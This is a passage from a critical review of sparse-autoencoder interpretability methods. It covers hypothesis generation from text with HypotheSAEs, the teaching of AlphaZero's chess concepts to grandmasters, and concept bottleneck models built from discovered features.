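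One of their two main positive examples is the method for generating hypotheses from text in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025). The other is work by Lindsey and colleagues, who used a close relative of the SAE to study how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it" and the second in "rabbit". As soon as the model had written the first line, features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were both active, which suggests that it had planned the rhyme before starting the second line. Experiments that intervened on the model supported this. When the same researchers looked at how a model adds 36 and 59, they found two features that would be hard to guess beforehand, one for sums of roughly 40 and 50 and another for a final digit of 5.

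The distinction fits the results, but Peng and colleagues drew it after the results were known, so the fit is only weak evidence for it. Peng and Movva also led the hypothesis study, so half of the main positive evidence comes from the people making the argument. The distinction also isn't sharp, since Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs are getting better at working with known concepts, including in steering. Kantamneni and colleagues also discovered flaws in their datasets without an SAE, by reading the texts that most activated an ordinary probe.

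A fairer test would use one dataset for both parts of the argument. If the argument is right, the SAE should predict the outcome less well than the activations do but give a better list of candidate concepts than methods without an SAE. The hypothesis study has enough detail to check this.

### From headlines to hypotheses

The method, HypotheSAEs, needs a set of texts with an outcome for each. Movva and colleagues used three such datasets:

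- Pairs of headlines that the website Upworthy tried out for the same article, with a record of which got the higher click rate (8,800 pairs for training and 4,400 held out).
- Restaurant reviews from Yelp, with ratings from one to five stars (200,000 and 10,000).
- Excerpts from speeches in the US Congress between 2005 and 2007, with the speaker's party (114,000 and 12,000).

Movva and colleagues used a ready-made model to turn each text into an embedding of 1,536 numbers, then trained a TopK SAE on the embeddings with a loss that didn't include the outcome. The SAEs were small, with 1,024 units for the reviews and 4,096 for the speeches, because each only had to cover one kind of text. For the headlines, they combined a dictionary of 256 units with one of 32 to get both narrow and broad features. They did choose these sizes by checking which SAE's features best predicted the outcome on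 validation data.

The next step selects features that predict the outcome. It fits a regression on the codes *z* with an L1 penalty on the weights *w*:

loss = average of (*y* − *w* · *z*)² + *λ*(|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₘ|)

The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, and the user adjusts *λ* until 20 nonzero weights remain. For outcomes with two values, such as party, the user fits a logistic version instead.

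GPT-4o then proposes three names for each of the 20 features, based on ten texts that activate the feature strongly and ten that activate it weakly. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, applies each name to 200 other texts, and the method keeps the name that best separates strong activations from weak ones. One resulting hypothesis is that headlines get more clicks if they mention being surprised or shocked.

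The last step tests the hypotheses on held-out texts. GPT-4o-mini reads each text and answers yes or no for each of the 20 descriptions. A regression then predicts the outcome from all 20 answers, and a hypothesis counts as significant if its *p*-value is below 0.0025 (0.05 divided by 20).

### What fresh annotation catches

The final test doesn't use the SAE, which is probably the best reason to trust the results. For example, a feature that turned on for only 40 of the 100 headlines that mention surprise would be a poor detector, but it might be enough to suggest the hypothesis, and the annotator could then find the other 60. If the feature's name is wrong, the annotator will mark different headlines from the ones that activated it, and the hypothesis will often fail.

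Movva and colleagues also prove a bound on how much a name can lose. They define separation as the difference in average outcome between texts with and without a property. For outcomes between 0 and 1,

separation of the name ≥ separation of the feature − (1 − *m*)/*q*

where *m* is the lower of the name's precision and recall, and *q* is the share of texts that lack the concept or the share where the feature is off, whichever is smaller. Suppose a feature has a separation of 0.30 and *q* is 0.9. If precision and recall are both 0.9, the named concept must have a separation of at least 0.19. If they are both 0.7, the bound guarantees nothing. Since 14 of the 15 significant headline hypotheses had separations between 0.09 and 0.16, a name would have to be very accurate for the bound to help. The annotation is therefore necessary.

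For one feature in the restaurant reviews, the best of ten names was "mentions disputes or issues related to billing or refunds", and annotations with that name explained 10% of the variation in ratings. Annotations with the worst name, which was about the restaurant responding to a complaint, explained 0.3%, which wasn't significant. Across 20 features, the best names together explained 76% of the variation and the worst names 61%.

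SAEs learn different features with different random seeds, but fresh annotation also makes this less of a problem. A hypothesis that has passed the test remains supported even if another run doesn't learn the same feature. The user could still miss a hypothesis that another run would have suggested.

The test can't rule out every annotation mistake. An annotator might answer "yes" to "criticizes the behavior or attitude of staff" for any angry review, even one that only complains about the food. The answers would then contain information about the rating that isn't part of the description, much like leakage in a concept bottleneck. Human annotation of a sample would show how often this happens.

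A concept that significantly predicts clicks also doesn't necessarily cause them. Upworthy assigned whole headlines to readers at random, so the headlines cause the difference in clicks between them. But a headline that mentions surprise may also be longer or mention a video, and the regression can adjust only for the other concepts on its list.

### Comparison with other ways to find concepts

Movva and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with three methods. BERTopic, a topic model, groups similar embeddings together. NLParam trains a small network with a bottleneck to predict the outcome, then uses a language model to label the bottleneck's neurons. HypoGenic has a language model propose hypotheses from labelled examples and revise them based on its mistakes. Each method produced 20 hypotheses per dataset, and all of them went through the same final test. The table gives the number of significant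 hypotheses and how well all 20 together predicted the outcome (AUC for headlines and speeches, *R*² for reviews).

| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Total significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 (0.69) | 15 (0.76) | 15 (0.70) | 45 of 60 |
| NLParam | 5 (0.66) | 11 (0.58) | 8 (0.65) | 24 of 60 |
| BERTopic | 1 (0.62) | 12 (0.65) | 10 (0.64) | 23 of 60 |
| HypoGenic | 3 (0.65) | 12 (0.78) | 5 (0.68) | 20 of 60 |

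HypoGenic predicts the ratings slightly better, but some of its hypotheses almost restate the rating, such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience". The SAE's hypotheses include food poisoning and dishonest business practices, which are more useful to someone who wants to know why customers were unhappy.

Counting significant hypotheses rewards variety, which makes sense when the aim is to find new ideas, but it gives a tiny effect the same weight as a large one. For example, one of the SAE's 15 hypotheses for the speeches is that Republicans talk more about economic growth. This hypothesis has a separation of only 0.01 and an AUC of 0.50 by itself, so it is significant only in combination with the others.

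These results also support the two-part test of the distinction, because they show that an SAE can be worse at prediction and better at suggesting concepts on the same data. On the headlines, predicting clicks from all the SAE's codes instead of the embeddings lowered the AUC by 0.08, the largest loss at any stage, but the SAE led to three times as many significant hypotheses as the best competing method. For the reviews, the main loss came from turning features into named concepts, and for the speeches, it came from keeping only 20 of the 4,096 features.

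It is less clear whether the rival methods were strong enough. Movva and colleagues generously allowed NLParam and HypoGenic up to 50 times the cost and running time of their own method, and up to 20,000 training texts, far more than in either method's original paper. But they ran HypoGenic with GPT-4o-mini, while using the larger GPT-4o to name the SAE's features. They also tuned the SAE separately for each dataset and left most of the settings for NLParam and HypoGenic at their defaults.

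One reason they give for using an SAE is that a language model can consider only a few examples at a time. This was a fair description of the 2024 models they used, but it may not hold for newer ones. A current model could read thousands of headlines at once and propose hundreds of concepts for the regression to choose from. The comparison doesn't include this kind of baseline, which would be the most informative one to add.

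The competing methods found some of the same concepts as the SAE. Peng and colleagues use surprise as their example of something an SAE can reveal, but NLParam also produced a significant hypothesis about surprise in headlines. Both NLParam and HypoGenic found that rhetorical questions reduce clicks, and the SAE found a similar concept, "asks a question directly to the reader". The SAE's advantage was mostly the number of other concepts it found.

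A user can test how much the SAE contributes by selecting numbers directly from the embedding instead of SAE features, while keeping the rest of the procedure the same. Peng and colleagues report that this gave worse hypotheses, and that human raters found the SAE's hypotheses more helpful than those of the rival methods.

HypotheSAEs is more clearly ahead on speed and cost when compared with the two methods that rely most on language models. On the speeches, it took 18 minutes and cost $1.29, compared with about 15 hours and $70 for NLParam and almost 10 hours and $11 for HypoGenic. BERTopic took 3 minutes and cost $0.19. When Movva and colleagues accepted the first name GPT-4o wrote for each feature instead of choosing the best of three, HypotheSAEs cost $0.15 and still produced 14 significant hypotheses, compared with BERTopic's 10.

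### Topics withheld, and lists that already existed

Real datasets don't come with a list of correct concepts, so Movva and colleagues also ran the procedure on texts that people had already sorted by topic. In a set of Wikipedia articles, they labelled every article on the five most common topics "1" and the rest "0", and withheld the topic names. The task was to identify the five topics in the "1" group.

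The method recovered "episodes of The Simpsons" and "hurricanes or tropical storms" exactly. For a topic on roads in the northeastern United States, it returned New York State routes, which is too narrow. The average F1 score between its hypotheses and the true topics was 0.58, compared with 0.48 for BERTopic and 0.15 for each of the other methods. With 15 topics, the scores were lower but the ranking was similar. On congressional bills, the method scored 0.67 and BERTopic scored 0.65, but BERTopic's topic names matched the true ones better.

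Movva and colleagues also compared their results with lists other researchers had made. For congressional speeches, Gentzkow and colleagues had published 300 two- and three-word phrases typical of one party or the other. Counting those phrases predicted the speaker's party with an AUC of 0.61. HypotheSAEs produced 100 hypotheses, of which 33 were significant, and adding these raised the AUC to 0.74. Twenty-eight of the 33 were still significant after controlling for the phrases.

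Some of the gain comes from phrases being ambiguous. "Oil companies" was listed as typical of Democrats, but a reader can't tell from the phrase whether the speaker was for or against them. The SAE's hypothesis was that Democrats criticise oil companies.

For the headlines, Batista and Ross had used a language model to produce five hypotheses, which human annotators then confirmed. Those five had an AUC of 0.59, and adding the SAE's 15 raised it to 0.70. All 15 remained significant. This is good evidence that the earlier lists were incomplete, but it doesn't show that the additions are surprising. Few readers will be surprised, for example, that Democrats criticised tax breaks for the wealthy.

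Some hypotheses may reflect circumstances rather than the speakers' views. In the main test, the strongest sign of a Republican was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", which senators use to get routine business through. Republicans held the majority at the time and so managed the schedule. A follow-up, *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026), lets the researcher control for such factors when selecting features. The selection step works with any statistical model, so this control is easy to add. If the researcher recorded whether each speaker was managing the schedule, the phrase might no longer be selected.

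*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) proposes testing a much larger set of features at once. Its SAE is trained on a separate collection of texts, so the texts under study don't influence the features. Testing so many hypotheses requires strict statistics, because even if none of 4,096 features were related to the outcome, about 205 would pass an ordinary 5% test by chance.

### Preferences, model differences and proteins

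The same procedure works for any outcome that people can attach to a text, such as which of two language model answers a person picked as better. Developers use these choices to train models, so it matters which qualities people reward. Peng and colleagues summarise a separate study, also led by Movva, that looked for SAE features predicting which answer wins. In some data, toxic answers won unusually often, and answers that emphasised environmental sustainability tended to lose.

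To check such a finding, a researcher can relabel the answers for toxicity and recompute how often the toxic ones win. Finding out why they win takes a further check, since annotators might like toxic answers or the alternative might have been a refusal. Comparing toxic answers only with other answers that attempt the task would separate these explanations.

Researchers have also used SAEs to find differences between language models. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) state each difference as a hypothesis and give its size. Requests for more context were more common in Grok-4's responses than in GPT-5's, by 45.6 points. Tables were more common in GPT-OSS-120B's responses than in a Qwen3 model's, by 38.1 points. Counting tables could confirm the second difference, but someone would first have to think of doing so.

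Another of their hypotheses concerns corrupted special characters, with a difference of 35.4 points. This may come from how someone stored or displayed the text rather than from how the model writes. The discovery is still useful, since the corruption could distort any other comparison that uses the same responses.

Peng and colleagues give a more obscure example from Tjuatja and Neubig, who compared two sizes of the OLMo2 model. The larger one was better at handling archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would". An evaluator would be unlikely to think of testing this skill.

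Discoveries in biology are harder to check this way. Peng and colleagues cite work by Adams and colleagues, who trained SAEs on the activations of protein language models. These models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Some SAE features predicted properties such as thermostability, how well a protein withstands heat. A person can read a headline and judge whether it mentions surprise, but usually can't tell from reading a protein sequence whether it has the property behind a feature. If the property is already on record, comparing the feature with databases of known protein structures would help. If it isn't, someone would have to change the relevant amino acids in a laboratory and measure whether the protein's stability changes as predicted.

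### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) is the most ambitious attempt to find concepts that people don't have. It studies AlphaZero, a program that learned chess only by playing against itself, and doesn't use an SAE. An earlier paper, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), had shown that probes can read many human chess concepts from the program's activations.

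AlphaZero chooses a move by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The search produces a preferred line of play and many worse ones. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept explains the preference, and looked for a direction *v* along which the preferred line scores higher at every step:

minimise |*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + … + |*v*ᵣ|

subject to *v* · *a*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *a*ₜ⁻ for every step *t*

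Here *a*ₜ⁺ is the network's activation after *t* steps of the preferred line, and *a*ₜ⁻ is the activation at the same step of a worse line. For plans that work by preventing something, the inequality is reversed. Minimising the sum keeps most entries of *v* at zero. As printed, the conditions also allow *v* to be all zeros, so a working version needs a minimum gap between the two sides of the inequality or a fixed length for *v*. Comparing the preferred line with several worse ones that branch off at different points leaves fewer directions that satisfy the conditions by chance.

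No human labels positions in this procedure, but the search partly replaces labels by sorting lines into better and worse. An ordinary image encoder has no equivalent.

Schut and colleagues took their starting positions from games where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger, chose different moves. The stronger version had probably learned something about these positions late in training. They then applied two filters to the resulting directions.

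The teachability filter checks whether a concept helps another player. For each direction, the researchers collected positions where the preferred line satisfies the same conditions. As the student, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of those positions. They trained it on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. As a control, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. A useful concept should improve the student more than random positions do. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

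The novelty filter compares AlphaZero's games with those of top human players. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from each through the network and found the main directions along which each set of activations varies. A direction's novelty score is

novelty = (error using *k* human directions) − (error using *k* AlphaZero directions)

where the error is how badly a weighted sum of those directions approximates *v*. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if the score was positive for every *k* they tried. This removed 27.1% of what was left, so fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters.

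A positive score means that a direction fits AlphaZero's games better than human games. It doesn't necessarily mean that the idea is new to humans, because players may know a plan but avoid it as too risky or too hard to calculate.

Four grandmasters took part in the final test, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's lines for those puzzles before solving new ones for the same concepts. A move counted as correct if it was the one AlphaZero chose.

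| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

All four grandmasters improved, the fourth by a single puzzle, and their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. Schut and colleagues note that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. The student network had a control with random positions, but the grandmasters did not, so some of their improvement may come from getting used to AlphaZero's general style rather than learning the particular concepts.

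One concept involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one puzzle for this concept, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, provoking a pawn to advance and attack it, then retreated to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the defence around the black king, which let White sacrifice the queen several moves later. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying AlphaZero's lines and two of four afterwards.

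Another concept involved playing for space while behind in material. Before the teaching, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle based on this concept, but he or she missed it in a later one. Schut and colleagues conclude that this player probably hadn't learned the concept.

Schut and colleagues say the concepts they found are difficult to label without oversimplifying, and they taught them only through examples. However, they describe one roughly as dynamic piece manoeuvres that span the board. They accept that provoking a pawn with a bishop is an old idea, but suggest that combining it with the planned queen sacrifice is new. They also found that this concept's vector was strongly related to those of the labelled concepts "space" and "recapture".

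So the concepts may be new combinations of familiar ones, which a long enough description could capture. Researchers could test this by giving other grandmasters only the best available description and checking whether they improve as much as those who saw examples. If they did, the concept would have been unnamed only because nobody had yet described it. De Santis and colleagues cite the study as a reason not to fix a bottleneck's concepts in advance, and that reason holds whether or not a description is enough.

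### Which of the three senses the discoveries reach

The table sorts the cases into three types: (1) the user didn't know which familiar concept was the answer, (2) the concept was missing from a list, or (3) no human word for the concept exists. It includes the first section's study of organism images, in which SAEs recovered anatomical traits whose labels the researchers had withheld.

| Case | Evidence | Sense |
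|---|---|---|
| Headlines, reviews and speeches | Fresh annotation of held-out texts | 1, and 2 where earlier lists existed |
| Topics of articles and bills | Withheld topic labels | 2 |
| Rhyming and addition in a language model | Interventions on the model | 1 |
| Human preferences between answers | Prediction of which answer wins | 1 |
| Differences between language models | Difference in how often a trait occurs | 1 |
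| Thermostability of proteins | Prediction of the property | Unclear |
| Traits of organisms in images | Withheld trait labels | 2 |
| AlphaZero's chess concepts | Teaching by example | Possibly 3 |

None of the SAE studies clearly reaches the third sense, and the one candidate that might do so used another method. This is only weak evidence that SAEs can't find such concepts, because the usual checks would miss them. Withholding a label is impossible when the concept has no word, and fresh annotation requires a description that a language model can apply to new texts. If HypotheSAEs selected a feature for such a concept, the nearest available name would probably predict the outcome poorly, and the user would discard the feature along with those that had predicted the outcome by chance.

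## Building a bottleneck from discovered features

A concept bottleneck normally starts from a list of concepts that someone wrote before checking whether the network could detect them. The user can instead train an SAE on the network's activations, work out what its units respond to, and build the bottleneck from those concepts. The bottleneck can then include concepts that nobody would have thought to list.

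Researchers have used SAEs to build concept bottlenecks in several ways. Rao and colleagues name every SAE unit and use the units as the bottleneck. De Santis and colleagues name the units, then train new detectors for those names, a design they call Mechanistic CBM. *Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) uses the SAE only to suggest phrases, then builds its final model, PCBM-ReD, from those phrases. *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) starts by selecting a small set of units and names them as the last step.

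| Design | Images used to train the SAE | Who names the features | What the outcome head receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discover-then-name | General photographs | CLIP, from a list of 20,000 words | SAE codes |
| Mechanistic CBM | The task's own images | GPT-4.1 | Scores from new detectors |
| PCBM-ReD | The task's own images | A language model reading image descriptions | An embedding rebuilt from phrases |
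| AnyBottle | General photographs, then the task's images | An automated agent, after selection | Codes of the selected SAE units |

Each design must handle features that lack a good name. Suppose one SAE unit responds to a faint texture along the edges of a gull's wing feathers. The texture helps to tell two species apart, but no word describes it.

### Where the features come from

Rao and colleagues train their SAE on CLIP embeddings of a large collection of general photographs, then reuse it for every task, changing only the linear head. With CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder, the bottleneck reached 72.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 73.3% for a linear probe on the embeddings. On Places365, a dataset of scenes, the two scored 53.5% and 53.4%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small images, the bottleneck was almost 3 points behind. A dictionary learned from general photographs may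 do well on scenes but have no atom for a fine detail such as the texture of a gull's feathers.

De Santis and colleagues instead decompose a network that already performs the task. For the birds, this network is a ResNet-18 that can tell the 200 species apart. They train the SAE without labels, but the species labels have already influenced the activations it learns from. This should make it easier to find traits that separate species, as well as any shortcuts the network has learned.

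De Santis and colleagues use small dictionaries, with 512 units for the birds and 8,192 for ImageNet. They avoid going above four times the length of the activation because they have to pay to annotate each unit. This cost limits the search for features, although rare traits may need a much larger dictionary.

They also remove units that are active on very few images, using the largest cutoff that keeps the fall in recovered loss to about 1%. On the birds, recovered loss fell only from 89.49% to 89.40%, so the removed units hardly mattered on average. But an average over 200 species barely reflects a trait that matters for two of them. If all the species were equally common and the feather texture raised accuracy by 20 points on two of them, overall accuracy would rise by only 0.2 points.

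### The unit itself, or a new detector

When the SAE's codes are the bottleneck, changing a unit's name doesn't change any prediction. In Rao and colleagues' design, the feather-texture unit would stay in the model under the nearest available word, perhaps "gravel", so the model would keep the information but its explanations would be misleading.

De Santis and colleagues tested several bottlenecks on a photograph of a great grey shrike. Their own model identified the bird mainly from "black mask across eyes". The discover-then-name model classified it as a scissor-tailed flycatcher, and its top concepts were "colors", "kramer", "field", "beige" and "flea". Some of these units may respond to real properties that no word on the list describes, but a reader can't tell from the explanation.

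A wrong name does affect predictions when someone uses it to decide which concepts to keep. Rao and colleagues trained a bottleneck with five concepts per class to separate landbirds from waterbirds, using photographs where landbirds always appeared on land and waterbirds on water. They then kept only the concepts related to birds. Accuracy on a test set without this pattern rose from 82.8% to 89.4%, and accuracy on waterbirds photographed on land rose from 57.5% to 71.3%. But anyone who chose concepts by name would remove the misnamed "gravel" concept along with the backgrounds.

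De Santis and colleagues avoid relying on the unit because its name may be wrong. For each name, they select up to 500 images that activate the unit strongly and an equal number that don't activate it, picked in the same way as for naming. GPT-4.1 receives these images in grids of 25, together with a reference grid of the unit's 25 most activating images, and marks which ones show the concept. A linear layer then learns to predict the marks from the activations:

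loss = average of cross-entropy(*ĉ*ᵢₖ, *c*ᵢₖ) over the annotated pairs of image *i* and concept *k*

Naming and annotation cost about $0.16 per concept, or roughly $44 for the 278 bird concepts.

The new detector learns what GPT-4.1 marks, which may differ from what the unit responds to. For example, GPT-4.1 might name the feather texture "mottled grey wings" and mark every bird that has them. The detector would then learn to detect mottled grey wings, and the concept list would no longer include the texture.

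The reference images could prevent this if GPT-4.1 used them to work out what the name left out. They do help a little. On bird traits that people had labelled, GPT-4.1's accuracy was 65.9% without reference images and 69.5% with them. (It reached 74.0% when it saw one image at a time, and the human labels are noisy, so a perfect annotator would also score below 100%.)

In another test, De Santis and colleagues replaced five of the 25 reference images with images of a different trait. GPT-4.1 then gave false positives on 23.2% of images showing that trait and 19.8% of ordinary negatives, a difference that was not statistically significant. They conclude that the name guides the annotation more than accidental patterns in the reference images do. This is reassuring when the name is right, but when it's wrong, it makes GPT-4.1 less likely to recover the unnamed property from the images. However,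 all 25 images would show the feather texture, not just five, so they could influence the annotation more than the replaced images did in this test.

The detectors predicted GPT-4.1's labels on new bird photographs with an average AUC of 0.90. VLG-CBM, whose concepts come from a language model, scored 0.62 on its own concepts when Grounding DINO labeled them across all images. De Santis and colleagues point out that these labels aren't ground truth, so a high score shows only that a concept is consistent and learnable. GPT-4.1 may also be the better annotator, which would raise the score regardless of where the concepts came from.

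### Accuracy with about five concepts

A bottleneck with thousands of units can match a linear probe's accuracy and still explain very little. De Santis and colleagues therefore compared models at an NCC of 5, where about five concepts account for 95% of the evidence for a class. The skin-lesion column shows the average of per-class accuracy over the seven classes, because some classes are much rarer than others.

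| Model | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted network | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.2% |
| Mechanistic CBM | 73.7% | 70.1% | 72.2% |
| VLG-CBM, every image annotated | 69.1% | 64.6% | too costly |
| Label-free CBM | 58.1% | 64.3% | 62.2% |
| Discover-then-name, ViT-B/16 | 48.1% | 42.5% | 60.2% |

Mechanistic CBM loses 3 to 5 points compared with the network it came from, much less than the other bottlenecks. Discover-then-name uses a different encoder, so the first row isn't its baseline. Rao and colleagues reported 79.5% on ImageNet with the same kind of encoder but without the limit on the number of concepts, which suggests their head uses many units for each decision.

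The lead over VLG-CBM could come from discovering the concepts or from GPT-4.1's better annotation. Two results are evidence for discovery. De Santis and colleagues repeated the procedure with InternVL3.5, an open-weights model that annotated less well, and still got 71.4% on the birds. Gong and colleagues found that discovered concepts gave higher accuracy than concepts a language model had written from general knowledge, when both were selected by the same procedure.

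Leakage makes accuracy weaker evidence for the named concepts. When random words replaced the concept names, Mechanistic CBM did clearly worse at an NCC of 3 to 5 but about equally well at 10 or more. The results at 5 are therefore better evidence for the named concepts than the slightly higher accuracies at higher NCC limits.

### Filtering by name

The SAE in Gong and colleagues' method isn't part of the final model. For each unit, they take the 20 images that activate it most, and a vision-language model describes each image without naming its class. A language model, which never sees the images, then reads the 20 descriptions and proposes ten phrases for what they have in common. A property that has no word is probably one of the first things a description leaves out, so the feather texture could be lost before the language model reads the descriptions.

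The language model next rates each phrase from 1 to 10. It is instructed to look for detailed, visible characteristics that distinguish the classes and to avoid shortcuts such as unrelated backgrounds. Only phrases that score above 6 are kept.

In a study with 39 volunteers, explanations from the full method scored higher than those from a version without the rating step on whether the concepts were visible, matched the image and had a clear causal link to the prediction. But a phrase's rating depends on how sensible it sounds, not on how much its feature helps. The invented features below show the problem.

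| What the feature responds to | Best phrase | Rating | Accuracy lost without the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black wing tips | "black wing tips" | 9 | 3 points |
| Pale ring around the eye | "pale ring around the eye" | 8 | 1 point |
| Feather-edge texture | "detailed grey feathers" | 4 | 5 points |
| Sand | "sandy beach" | 2 | 4 points |

A cutoff of 6 removes the two most useful features, the sand and the feather texture. Discarding the sand may be right for a classifier, but a user who wanted to know what the network relies on would want to see it. The cutoff removes the feather texture only because its phrase is vague. If the user sorted by lost accuracy before looking at the ratings, the texture would be at the top of the list with a poor name, and that would be a good reason to look at its photographs.

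Gong and colleagues then choose phrases that rebuild the image embeddings as closely as possible. They add one phrase at a time, always the one that most reduces the remaining error, and reject any phrase whose embedding is a weighted sum of those already chosen. Each image embedding becomes

*a* = *w*₁*t*₁ + *w*₂*t*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*t*ₘ + *ε*

where *t*ⱼ is CLIP's text embedding of phrase *j*, *w*ⱼ is the phrase's score for this image and *ε* is whatever the phrases can't express. The method discards *ε* and trains a linear head on the rest.

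If each image had only a few phrases, *ε* would contain most of what has no name. But in the main experiments, the search for the number of phrases per image starts at 650, and the embeddings have 768 numbers, so very little is left in *ε*. CLIP's accuracy without task-specific training averaged 69.69% over 11 datasets with the original embeddings and 69.73% with the rebuilt ones. The feather texture would probably survive this step, but as small adjustments to the scores of hundreds of phrases about other things. So would the sand, even though the rating step removed its phrase.

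This also explains why the trained model's average accuracy of 86.97% is so close to the linear probe's 87.38%. The bottleneck of Yang and colleagues, which uses long lists of phrases from a language model, reached 85.72%. These figures are not comparable with the results for about five concepts. Gong and colleagues did test smaller sets of phrases on three of the datasets, where accuracy had almost stopped rising by 300 phrases and was still reasonable with 50.

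Merging can remove features too. De Santis and colleagues combine units whose names have text embeddings with a cosine similarity above 0.98. This saves money when two units are duplicates, but two different textures that GPT-4.1 names "grey wings" would also become one concept. The number of merges depends heavily on the naming model. InternVL3.5 produced more generic names than GPT-4.1, so more units merged, leaving 195 bird concepts instead of 278 and 1,768 ImageNet concepts instead of 2,648. Accuracy on ImageNet at an NCC of 5 fell from 72.2% to 56.8%, partly because of poorer annotation.

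### Adding named concepts to an SAE

Kulkarni and colleagues start from the opposite problem, an SAE that lacks concepts the user wants. They named the 65,536 units of their CLIP SAE using several concept lists. The units covered 96% of a list of 1,197 basic visual concepts, but only 55% of a list of 7,827 concepts related to ImageNet, the dataset the SAE was trained on. A concept counts as missing if it isn't the best name for any unit, so a list with many near-synonyms will look poorly covered even when the SAE has the information.

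Only 19% of the units were above average on both naming and the steering test with LLaVA. This share is less informative about the SAE than it appears, because the cutoffs are the averages. About 39% of the units were above average on naming and 44% on steering, so 17% would be above average on both if the two scores were unrelated. The more informative result is that a unit's naming score barely predicts its steering score.

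Their method, the concept bottleneck SAE or CB-SAE, adds the two scores for each unit, keeps the 30,000 units with the highest totals and deletes the rest. It then adds new units for concepts on the user's list that the remaining units don't cover. CLIP scores each missing concept against each training image, and these scores take the place of human labels. The original units stay frozen while the new ones learn three things:

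- to match CLIP's concept scores
- to restore the part of the activation that the deleted units used to rebuild
- to change the activation so that the same concept scores can be read back from it, which should help with steering

The table gives average scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1, for steering with one unit on and all the others off.

| Units | Naming score | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
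| Original SAE | 0.154 | 0.198 |
| Deleted units | 0.084 | 0.144 |
| Kept units | 0.238 | 0.263 |
| Added units | 0.323 | 0.231 |
| Kept and added units | 0.244 | 0.261 |

Nearly all of the improvement over the original SAE comes from deleting the lowest-scoring units, which raises the average even if the remaining units are no better. The added units have the best naming scores, and they provide concepts that the user asked for, which an ordinary SAE can't guarantee.

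Deletion is the worrying step for discovery. The feather-texture unit would probably score badly on both tests, because they rely on words, and the method would delete it as useless. Kulkarni and colleagues also ran a version that steers an image generator and compares the new image with the 16 photographs that activate the unit most. This steering score is computed without a name, so an unnamed unit could do well on it, though the naming score would still count against the unit.

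Other designs leave some units unnamed. Stammer and colleagues describe Concept-SAE, by Ding and colleagues, as adding supervision to the SAE's training loss so that some units match concepts chosen by the user. The rest remain free to learn whatever helps with reconstruction. AlignSAE does something similar for language models, and according to Kulkarni and colleagues it adds a penalty meant to keep the named concepts separate from the free units. A free unit could still learn the feather texture, but someone would have to find it among the others.

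### Selecting before naming

AnyBottle makes that search shorter by selecting units for their effect on the prediction. Stammer and colleagues first train a black-box probe, which they call the teacher, on the same frozen encoder. They then build up the bottleneck one unit at a time:

1. Fit the teacher's outputs as a weighted sum of the codes selected so far, and compute the error that remains for each image.
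2. Take the images with the largest errors and find the regions that influence the teacher but not the current bottleneck.
3. List the SAE units that are active in those regions, and drop any that appear in too few images.
4. Add the unit that best matches the remaining errors.

For a single outcome, the match in the last step is

score of unit *j* = |Σ *c*ᵢⱼ*r*ᵢ| / √(Σ *c*ᵢⱼ²)

where *c*ᵢⱼ is the unit's code for image *i* and *r*ᵢ is the remaining error. On a set of ten everyday classes, the eleventh round added a unit for toothed chains, which helped with chainsaws, and the fifteenth added one for small spheres, which helped with golf balls. Selection stops when the bottleneck is close enough to the teacher or further rounds stop helping.

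The starting dictionary had 8,192 units. The table shows how many remained and how the bottleneck's accuracy compared with the teacher's.

| Dataset | Units kept | Difference from teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 10 everyday classes | 34 | +0.3 points |
| 10 dog breeds | 37 | −1.8 |
| 20 animals and machines | 76 | −0.3 |
| 15 kinds of machine | 110 | +0.3 |
| 102 kinds of flower | 166 | +1.1 |
| 7 kinds of skin lesion | 447 | −2.2 |

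On all but one dataset, this is fewer concepts than any of four earlier methods used. One of them, the bottleneck without predefined concepts by Schrodi and colleagues, also discovers its concepts but uses a gate to choose among them for each image. AnyBottle varies the number of concepts per image too. Its head is trained to predict from the first few selected units as well as from all of them, so it can stop adding concepts once its confidence is high enough. It was over 90% confident about a gorilla image after two concepts, but needed 14 to reach 95% on a polar bear image.

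Accuracy is again weak evidence that these are the right features. When Stammer and colleagues chose units at random, the bottlenecks needed 231 units on average instead of 145, and their accuracy was 2.1 points below the teacher's instead of 0.4. On the flower dataset, random selection was about as accurate as the full method, though it used 231 units instead of 166.

Naming comes last, when only a few dozen or a few hundred units remain. That is few enough for an automated agent to test each name, for example by editing an image to see whether a unit tracks colour or shape. Stammer and colleagues recommend that a person also check the names. The feather texture could pass selection without a name and reach this stage with evidence that it helps to predict the species. A person would be much more likely to notice it among 40 units than among 8,192.

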